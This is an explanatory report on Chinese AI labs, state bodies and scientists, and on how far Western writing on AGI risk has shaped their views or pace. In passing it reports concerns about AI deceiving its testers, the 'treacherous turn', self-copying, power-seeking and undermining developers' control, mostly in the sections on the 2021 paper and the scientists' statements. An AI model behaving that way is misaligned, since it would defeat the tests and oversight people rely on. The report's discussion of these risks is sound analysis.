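# Chinese AI labs, the speed of AGI development and the influence of Western writing on AGI risk

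## The labs, the state bodies and what would count as influence

Chinese AI labs are the companies and state-backed institutes in China that train large AI models. Some of their leaders say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers, mostly in the United States and Britain, have argued in books, essays and open letters that AGI could bring catastrophe and that its builders should take more care or more time. People in China have read a good deal of this writing, but it is much harder to find out whether it has changed what Chinese labs build or how fast they build it.

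Two events in 2026 seem to point in opposite directions on Western influence. In AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (18 May 2026), a researcher described a large and mostly sympathetic mainland readership for four Western essays on the dangers of advanced AI. On 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese scientists rejected calls from the heads of the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to slow the most advanced work. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount," according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). The Foreign Ministry had already complained of "fearmongering" in September, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

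These facts don't contradict each other. The readers of technology accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app, are mostly not the people who advise the government. And someone can accept that AI may escape human control without concluding that it should be delayed. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao himself wanted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. So whether Western writing has had an influence depends largely on who is speaking, what they mean, and what counts as influence.

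### The companies and the state-backed labs

DeepSeek, probably the Chinese lab best known abroad, is the research arm of a quantitative trading firm, as Lockwood points out in a short note on Chinese AI start-ups. Three other major labs are teams inside large internet companies: Qwen at Alibaba, Seed at ByteDance (which developed TikTok) and Hunyuan at Tencent. China AI Map's *Funding raised* notes that their parent companies pay for them, so they have no venture investors to satisfy.

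Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax began as start-ups. Chinese media and investors count them among the six "AI tigers", all listed by Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, according to Second Talent's *Top 10 Chinese AI Companies*, so they would now have to consider public shareholders if they thought about holding a model back.

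On 10 January, the day after the second listing, Tsinghua and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. It brought together Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder; Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive; Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead at the time; and Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who came from OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covers what they said. These labs matter well outside China. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access models from many firms, were all Chinese. Many of the labs' models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

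Three of the labs are state-backed. The blogger logogram, in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as a nonprofit founded in 2018 to do advanced research and support the city's AI industry. Its chairman is Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor. Logogram judges that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by Zhou Bowen, does much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Gao Wen directs the third lab, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.

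Men like Gao are hard to classify because they run state institutes, speak as scientists and advise the government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, is also a government adviser, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describes him as an important outside adviser to China's cabinet. It is still useful to distinguish four groups of speakers: researchers at companies, heads of companies, senior academics and officials. Analysts sometimes conflate them. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), for instance, cites a remark by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is a certainty as part of the evidence that the party-state considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. One businessman's speech is weak support for that claim. If logogram is right that Chinese companies work under "constraints and prods" from the party-state but are not wholly driven by it, Wu's remark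 is mainly evidence about Alibaba.

### The state bodies

The State Council is China's cabinet. It issued the two main national plans for AI, in 2017 and 2025, and it has put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for 2026, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* reports. Most of the detailed work happens a level lower. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI*, sets out who does what there:

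- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator. It writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI, and it doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission, which gives it a short path to the top leadership.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, coordinates AI policy across government. The leadership gave it this role after ChatGPT came out, without announcing it.
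- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after industrial uses and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy.

The Foreign Ministry is the body that foreigners hear from most and probably the one that matters least to a lab. It lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the other state bodies, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When its spokesman attacks American calls for a slowdown, we learn China's diplomatic line but not what the CAC will require of DeepSeek's next model.

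Asia Society also finds that no single Chinese body has both the skill to evaluate frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) and authority over them. It finds the same gap in the United States. So it is not obvious which office in Beijing would make a decision to slow down. Sheehan himself calls parts of his account informed speculation, because the internal politics are very hard to see from outside.

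### AGI, loss of control and slowing down

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) began its search for Chinese statements with this term. Speakers differ over what it covers, as they do in English. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alibaba's Wu clearly distinguishes the two, saying that AGI is certain to come and that superintelligence is the ultimate goal. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, seems to tie superintelligence to machines acquiring "subjective consciousness", which is a different idea and would call for different precautions.

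Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a scale that runs from deviation through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. In Chinese sources the phrase has a wider range of meanings. Zhang said in 2022 that we had "already lost control" of neural networks while they were still rudimentary, by which he meant that they behaved unreliably. The 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, an official but non-binding catalogue of AI risks, refers to losing control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a worry about terrorists. A separate passage deals with keeping humans in charge of the AI itself. A count of how often *shikong* appears in Chinese documents would mix these meanings.

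In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors with little human work. Many recent calls for caution are specifically about this process, because people might have less time to check each successive generation of models.

A slowdown means deliberately developing the most capable models more slowly than would be possible, while a pause means stopping completely for a time. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, made the best-known request for a pause in a 2023 open letter, asking for six months without training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more recently proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would be a slowdown. A Chinese expert can reject one and be open to the other.

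### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and only context shows which is meant. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that the word therefore blurs the distinction between the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in English and a much wider set of concerns, from model cybersecurity to politically sensitive content.

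Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security". The drafters' English version of the Governance Framework uses "safety" throughout, while an article about it in the state-run China Daily refers to "AI security risks". In their paper, Wasil and Durgin call a 2024 standard for generative AI "Security Requirements", while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the title as "Safety Requirements". An English reader might well think these were two different documents.

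The problem affects pledges as well as titles. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw it as evidence of a surprising consensus with Western developers on guarding against catastrophe. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville objected that ten of the seventeen had also helped draft a CAC standard on *anquan*. That standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. To comply, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Sample questions that accompanied the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

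Colville is right that the word alone proves nothing, and that political control comes first in China's binding rules. But he may go too far in reading the pledge mainly through that standard. The 2024 standard, also largely about forbidden content, includes a warning to providers to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's own website that the Governance Framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang put all three in one phrase, evidently seeing them as parts of one subject. Readers can best judge a promise of *anquan* in a Chinese text by the particular harm it names and the test it prescribes.

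### Four grades of influence

"Influence" could mean anything from someone clicking on a translated essay to a lab cancelling a training run. The table lists four levels of influence, with an invented example of each.

| Grade | Meaning | Invented example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Someone has read the writing | An engineer at a Beijing lab reads a translated essay on her phone | Her own account, a citation, view counts for the translation |
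| Endorsement | Someone agrees with it in public | Her director tells a conference that the essay is right about loss of control | A signature or a speech, preferably in Chinese to a home audience |
| Adoption | A lab or regulator uses its methods or rules | The lab starts to run a test that the essay proposed | Test results, staff and budgets, a credit to the source |
| Effect on pace | A lab builds more slowly because of it | A model fails the test and the lab puts off its next training run by four months | A dated delay, with records or testimony that give the reason |

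The evidence doesn't show that reaching one of these means the next is near. View counts show that someone opened a page, but not whether that person works at Moonshot. The AI Frontiers study conjectures that the Chinese writers who summarise Western essays may influence key lab employees. Most of the coverage it examined took no position on the essays.

Huang Tiejun is an example of the gap between endorsement and adoption. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which was a strong endorsement. But according to logogram, BAAI, the institute he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. Huang also later said that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield.

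Tracing where an adopted idea came from is also difficult. Zhou Bowen argues for an "AI-45° Law", which says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He introduced it soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, had published a similar graph. Logogram suspects that he borrowed the idea, and the timing makes that plausible, though two people worried about the same problem could also draw the same chart independently. In any case, the law doesn't require anyone to slow down, because a lab can satisfy it by doing more safety work while building as fast as before.

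An effect on pace is the hardest to show, because Chinese labs have other reasons to be slow. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites practitioners who said that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading international ones. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes how Chinese firms also have to follow more rules than the foreign rivals they are trying to catch. A model may therefore be late because its lab lacked chips or was waiting for the CAC. Showing an effect would require a delay that the lab could have avoided and a credible reason to connect it with AGI risk. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have claimed such delays at their own companies, but even those claims are self-reports.

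Warnings about AGI could also speed up its development. Readers may come away believing that AGI is near and enormously powerful, and some may decide to hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", one of the four essays in the readership study, argues for American dominance through an AI Manhattan Project. A Chinese planner who read it might conclude that China should move faster too.

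### How far to trust what people say

Nearly all the evidence on these questions is statements, and people in China do not speak freely about everything. Logogram's advice seems sensible: prominent figures will generally avoid contradicting the Party, and some will repeat a message on instruction, but experts have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership has not settled on a view. AGI risk has mostly been such a subject. Once an official line exists, a statement is weaker evidence of what the speaker thinks.

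Speakers also have interests. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that when leading figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said in January 2026 that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States, one analyst suggested they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. Zhang Bo, who has warned about unsafe AI for years, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Some academics may talk about AGI risk largely to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists. logogram thinks this motive is most likely where the engagement is recent and thin.

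Most of the scientists in logogram's study were speaking in Chinese, at events in China, with no promotion abroad. Their talk of AI risk is therefore unlikely to be a show for foreigners, which is a common suspicion in Washington about such talk from China. Sheehan and Singer apply a similar check to the Governance Framework and conclude that it was mainly for domestic use. Its official English translation suggests a foreign audience, but the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after, and an earlier edition had already led to Chinese technical standards. An article in the English edition of the state-backed Global Times, by contrast, should be presumed to be aimed at foreigners.

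Selection is a less obvious problem. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that some senior Chinese figures hold such views, but not how common those views are. Interviews are selective too, because researchers who agree to meet a foreign delegation are probably more interested in foreign debates than those who don't. They may still be guarded. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, lab leaders told Asia Society's visitors that they felt no government pressure to close their models, while the press was reporting that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the best ones.

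Many of these statements reach English readers at second or third hand. Faisal and the Free Press Journal both took their accounts of the Hong Kong forum from the South China Morning Post, so their agreement about what Gao said doesn't corroborate the Post's report.

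## Chinese researchers and AGI risk before ChatGPT, 2014–2022

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese newspapers had been reporting Western warnings about advanced AI for eight years. A few scientists in Beijing had read some of the books behind the warnings and begun to write about the subject themselves. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist, so the evidence from this period is mostly about senior academics, and we can learn little from it about the companies.

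### Hawking, Kurzweil and an essay on WeChat

In June 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said on American television that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future. Eight days later Science and Technology Daily reported the remark to Chinese readers in *机器人“进化”卡在哪？* ("Where is robot 'evolution' stuck?", 2014) and compared it to films in which robots rule the world.

The next warning, a long essay on superintelligence by the American blogger Tim Urban, reached many more people. It was published in January 2015, and a Chinese translation was circulating widely on WeChat the following month. The essay drew on the idea of the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and transform society, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted for 2045. Wang (2015), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, called the whole theory junk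 science in *奇点理论*, published in the China Computer Federation's magazine. He objected that it had no mathematical formulation and no testable measure, and that he had found no papers by Kurzweil in the main American AI association's library. He argued that speech recognition still failed on strong accents and machine translation from Chinese was poor, so there was "no need at all to worry".

Much of this attacks Kurzweil's credentials. The technical failings were real in 2015, but they bear on when machines might overtake people, not on whether people could control them afterwards. Wang's twelve references don't include *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful case. His article still shows that a Chinese AI researcher encountered this kind of writing early and rejected it.

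By April 2017, Chinese readers could find the idea of recursive self-improvement in Hawking's own words. In *霍金最新演讲*, Hawking warned that AI could "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", leaving people unable to compete because their biological evolution is slow. Sina Finance (2017) published the speech in English and Chinese on 27 April.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari lectured in Beijing that July, and a round table held by the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao discussed his prediction that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu Hai, one of the speakers, replied that the prediction failed because machines had intelligence but no consciousness (Wenhui Bao, 2017). This would not have persuaded Bostrom, whose argument requires a machine to have goals and ability but not feelings. The round table also discussed whether China was leading or following in AI. Wei Hui, another speaker,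 thought it was a little behind the United States and short of original research (Wenhui Bao, 2017). The State Council's 2017 plan came out in the same month as the lecture.

### Huang Tiejun's "super brain"

In January 2015, before Urban's essay had appeared in Chinese, Huang Tiejun, now BAAI's chairman, published a newspaper article asking whether humans could build a "super brain". According to logogram's summary, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to copying the brain, either physically or in simulation. He thought machines could then outperform people because their components are better than neurons and because they can run without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve themselves. He expected that we would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass people.

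Huang was mostly hopeful about a super brain. He thought it might be less narrow-minded than humanity and might take people with it into a grander stage of evolution, though he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He ended by translating a line of Alan Turing's into classical Chinese. Some of this resembles Kurzweil, and Huang has also tended to expect AGI in about 2045. But he got there through brain science and new hardware, and the shared date doesn't prove that he borrowed it.

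He kept to that route. *Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) starts from the theoretical limits of conventional computers and reviews designs modelled on the brain. Two years earlier he had sat on a conference panel with the research head of the security company 360 and the technology chief of the speech-recognition firm Unisound. The panel was asked whether big data and deep learning could lead to general AI or whether researchers needed another path (Huodongjia, *2017GAITC唇枪舌战*, 2017). So some people in Chinese companies were discussing AGI in public by 2017, at least as an engineering problem.

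### The 2021 paper on the risks of strong AI

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the best early test of direct Western influence. It came out in June 2021 in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. Liu Yuqing is the first of its seven authors, and Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen come last, where senior colleagues usually appear. An Academy project on strategy for safe and controllable AI funded the work, so its intended readers presumably included policy advisers as well as engineers. Gao put development first in December 2026, but he had earlier signed this paper, which states that an intelligence explosion would by default end in disaster. We don't know how much of it he wrote.

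Liu and colleagues define AGI (强人工智能, literally "strong AI") as a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour, and they give consciousness a central place in it. They name three sources of risk:

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** If a brain-like machine diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate statistically how often it is right, but they can't see which facts about the patient it used or whether noise has swayed it.
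- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The examples are a European rocket lost because a number was too precise for the hardware to hold, and the "flash crash" on Wall Street.
- **Autonomous consciousness that people can't control.** An AGI that designs the rules of its own evolution could improve itself until it is far beyond human understanding.

They would assess a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. They concede that behaviour is a poor guide, because an AGI can devise its own strategies, so how it behaves in early tests is weak evidence of its later reliability. They use Bostrom's idea of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and may stop once it is strong.

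Their remedies for the research stage include better theory, explicit rules on what a system may do, and a monitor that interrupts improper actions. They also want common standards for models, training, data and safety. Much of the passage on standards deals with making neural networks run faster on standard chips, which does little for safety and could bring AGI closer.

For the stage when AGI is in use, they go through Bostrom's four ways of giving a very capable system safe motives:

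- Direct specification means writing down rules or goals. Liu and colleagues point out that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law against harming humans leaves "harm" and "human" undefined. A machine told to keep people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles.
- Domesticity means giving the system modest ambitions, so that it chooses to stay within set limits.
- Augmentation means starting with an agent whose motives are already good and making it more intelligent. The motives may not survive the change.
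- Indirect normativity means giving the system a procedure for working out the right standards itself.

They also recommend loading human values into AGI, cooperating internationally and training more Chinese specialists. They do not propose to delay AGI.

The reference list has 23 entries, nine of them foreign. Only three of those nine are Western works on the dangers of advanced AI: *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), whose first author was Dario Amodei. *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is not on the list. The list cites the English editions of Bostrom's and Tegmark's books, but the authors may have read translations.

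Bostrom is more important to the paper than a count of its references suggests. Liu and colleagues cite his book at five points, more often than any other work, and draw most of their discussion of motives from it. Tegmark supplies one image, which he took from the roboticist Hans Moravec, of machine competence as a rising sea that gradually covers a landscape of human abilities. The idea of brain-like hardware is Huang's own, and four of the 23 references are his publications.

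Logogram finds the paper meandering and doubts that it was a serious attempt to propose research. Logogram complains, for example, that the paper suggests evolutionary algorithms as a way to instil human values, then abruptly says that imitating how people acquired their values would work only for a whole-brain emulation. The paper seems to condense Bostrom's chapter on the same problem, which would help explain the jump. That chapter discusses evolution, reinforcement learning and the human way of acquiring values in that order, and makes the same remark about emulations. The paper is therefore strong evidence of exposure to Bostrom's ideas and fair evidence of endorsement, but not of adoption, since it reports no experiment and no practice at any lab. It also says that Chinese universities and companies were concentrating on developing AI and paid little attention to AGI safety. The journal's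 website shows almost 24,000 visits to the article and no citations of it.

The paper also describes a disagreement among Chinese scientists that owed less to Western books. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that recent progress had all been in narrow AI. According to Liu and colleagues, he advised against actively pursuing AGI because of worries about it. Huang replied in the next issue that the evolution of intelligence was unstoppable and that people should not confine themselves to narrow systems. This exchange took place five years before the Western letter calling for a pause, which Huang signed.

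### Worries with other origins

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua argued that existing AI systems trained on data lacked robustness, controllability and explainability, and that a "third generation" would have to combine this approach with the older, knowledge-based one. According to logogram, he was calling these problems "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern" before ChatGPT appeared. In 2022 he singled out fraud using deepfakes, dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, and recommended rigorous evaluation and supervision throughout development. The Californian and European rules that now require something similar came later, so he can't have taken the idea from them.

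Marxist philosophers had a different starting point. Yuan argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* that the benefits and risks of AI both come from how people use it, and that this use ultimately depends on a society's mode of production. On this view, the remedy is mainly political, and slower technical progress would not help much by itself.

It is harder to tell whether other texts drew on Western writing. Chen and Chen (2018) wrote in *基于风险的人工智能研究* that many experts considered AI's global risks greater than those of nuclear technology, and that a very large potential harm deserves serious attention even if its probability is low. The second point is standard in Western writing on catastrophe, but also in ordinary risk analysis.

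### The Beijing Principles and Zeng Yi's survey

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, did more than most to establish institutional work on long-term AI risk in China. He led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. The encyclopedia entry *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)* describes them as an initiative for the long-term research, governance and planning of AI, aimed at "beneficial AI for mankind and nature". Western researchers were already using the phrase "beneficial AI", and the Chinese headline on Hawking's 2017 speech had referred to AI benefiting humanity and the home it depends on, but the wording is too general to trace to a particular source. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng was still arguing that safety should be the top priority.

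He also surveyed other people's views on "strong AI", which the survey used to mean both AGI and superintelligence. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the answers, which were collected from 18 May to 14 July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The 13 questions were shared publicly and through WeChat contacts, and 1,032 people gave valid responses. More than 76 per cent of the AI scholars and developers among them thought that strong AI could be achieved.

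| View | All respondents | Holders of academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | about 69% | 69% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with it | about 69% | 76% |

If everyone answered both of the first two questions, at least 45 per cent of respondents must have believed both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it anyway. When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned uncontrollability. Respondents in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk, though most of them did.

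These figures aren't representative of Chinese AI researchers. Only 29 per cent of the sample, or roughly 300 people, worked in AI research or development, while 38 per cent came from professions outside science and scholarship. People chose whether to take part, and those who follow an AI ethics centre on WeChat are probably more interested in such questions than their colleagues. The column for academic honours covers about 60 people whom four Chinese scientific bodies had invited, with help from Huang. Its higher figure for existential risk amounts to two or three people. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish someone who fears a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from someone who expects extinction.

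Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than experts abroad. They based this on the roughly 89 per cent who placed it "after 2120" or earlier, while a Western survey had given 2109 as the comparable date. But "after 2120" has no upper limit, so the 89 per cent includes everyone who named any date. The most common answer was 2050.

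## Scientists who signed warnings and joined dialogues, 2023–2026

After ChatGPT appeared, foreign groups worried about advanced AI began to collect Chinese signatures. Between March 2023 and April 2026, a small number of senior scientists, many of them at Tsinghua University, signed eight public warnings and proposals. Signing a fixed text is good evidence of endorsement, but it is weaker evidence about the labs, because few of the signatories worked for a company that builds frontier models.

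### The open letters

The first warning was the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. Huang Tiejun signed it, and so did Zeng Yi, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, has an interest in finding Chinese allies. Neither man worked for a company, though BAAI, which Huang led, trained large models itself. More than 30,000 people signed, and they may include engineers from Chinese firms whom nobody has noticed. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quoted supporters in mainland China and Hong Kong who thought progress was "too fast", but also mentioned practitioners who accused the people behind the letter of spreading fear.

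Leading Chinese technology firms responded about a week later that they did not want a pause or a slowdown and promised more work on responsible AI instead, according to a picture caption in China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). The public did not seem keen on a pause either. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that about 27 per cent of the 566 people in China surveyed by Zeng's AI ethics centre supported a pause of at least six months. The survey was an anonymous online questionnaire, so the figure is rough, but it fits Zeng's earlier survey, in which most respondents saw an existential risk and still wanted strong AI.

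Huang seems to have overestimated the letter's effect. In mid-2025 he claimed that it was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including its first reasoning model.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, was much easier to sign because it was a single sentence that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority and proposed no policy. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese signatories among more than 370: Zeng, Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, who runs a Tsinghua institute for AI research and was once president of the search company Baidu. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of the Chinese signatories worked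 for a company.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a far stronger demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Zhang Ya-Qin signed again. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua dean and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, also signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*.

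A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute also listed a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives who signed, without naming his company. Zhipu's chief executive is called Zhang Peng, and he had signed a related text in Beijing the year before, but the name is common, so the match is weak evidence that he signed this one. Even a lab head who signed would not have promised to slow down soon, because the ban covers only systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company could still build AGI of roughly human ability as fast as it liked.

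### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese scientists had a bigger part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings that each end in a joint statement. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the series in October 2023 with two Western computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. According to the IDAIS website, the Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

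The first meeting took place near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, where China's government signed a separate declaration. In a joint statement, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. No one from a Chinese company signed the statement. That week, Yao and other Chinese academics also backed calls for an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits of advanced systems, and procedures for shutting them down immediately.

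That changed in Beijing in March 2024, when the participants proposed "red lines" prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, both signed. This is the strongest endorsement by company figures in the series, because the ban on autonomous self-improvement, if enforced, would rule out a path to superintelligence that several labs find attractive. However, because the ban covers only autonomous self-improvement, a lab whose engineers approve each step could say that it had complied.

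In Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to enforcement. Their statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require frontier developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. States could make market access depend on meeting global standards. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, signed this statement.

| Document | Main request | Signatories from China include | From Chinese companies building large models |
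|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi | None reported |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan Xianyuan | None among the three reported |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | A third of AI research spending on safety | Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin | None |
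| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for development | Yao, Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Proof of safety to national authorities; emergency agreements | Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan | Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests; red lines that others can verify | Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin | Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |
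| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A conditional ban | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Possibly Zhang Peng |

Four people from Chinese companies training large models signed these texts, not counting the doubtful case in 2025. Two came from Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua, where Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin teach and Tang is still a professor. The signatures may therefore reflect university ties as much as any general feeling in the industry. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot appears on the four dialogue lists.

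IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the Shanghai list in full. It includes people with closer ties to the state, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under MIIT. Zhou Bowen attended the meeting, which his Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host, but his name isn't on the list.

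In April 2026 the dialogue moved to London and took up a more immediate subject, cyberattacks. The participants expected that, on current trends, groups or individuals with very few resources would obtain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. Loss of control appears only near the end of the text, as one of the broader risks ahead.

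The London statement nevertheless contains the proposal that bears most directly on Chinese labs. Governments and developers would set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, and a model that crossed one would have to undergo tests and possibly wait before wider release. The signatories wanted a legal compact because they thought voluntary promises would not be enough. They considered delay particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after release. A lab could continue training while a release was delayed.

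Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints an official Chinese translation of the statement, followed by the English original. In the English, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while in the Chinese it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The discrepancy is probably a slip, but it means Chinese signatories and Chinese readers may not be endorsing exactly the same text.

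### What the scientists argue

Joint statements don't show how differently the scientists reason. Yao worries mainly about deception. In June 2025 he warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and asked for attention to "existential risks", as MIRI reports from the South China Morning Post. If he is right, tests will become less reliable as models become more dangerous, because a model that can deceive its testers can pass their tests. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues had taken a similar worry from Bostrom. In July 2025 Yao signed the Shanghai statement, which went further, saying that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control.

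Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that doing so might take decades. In a 2024 interview he compared how it would see humans to how humans see ants. The comparison shows only that a very intelligent system could be indifferent to us. The argument that it could be dangerous also requires its goals to conflict with ours, and Zeng cited a common belief that it would compete with people for resources. If giving it a reason to protect us takes decades, the six-month pause he signed in support of could have been little more than a start.

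At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public panel in Washington on existential risk from AI. The speakers were Zeng, Xue Lan, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to a summary by Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026), the institute that Xue runs, all four speakers wanted stronger international cooperation and agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and no longer distant science fiction.

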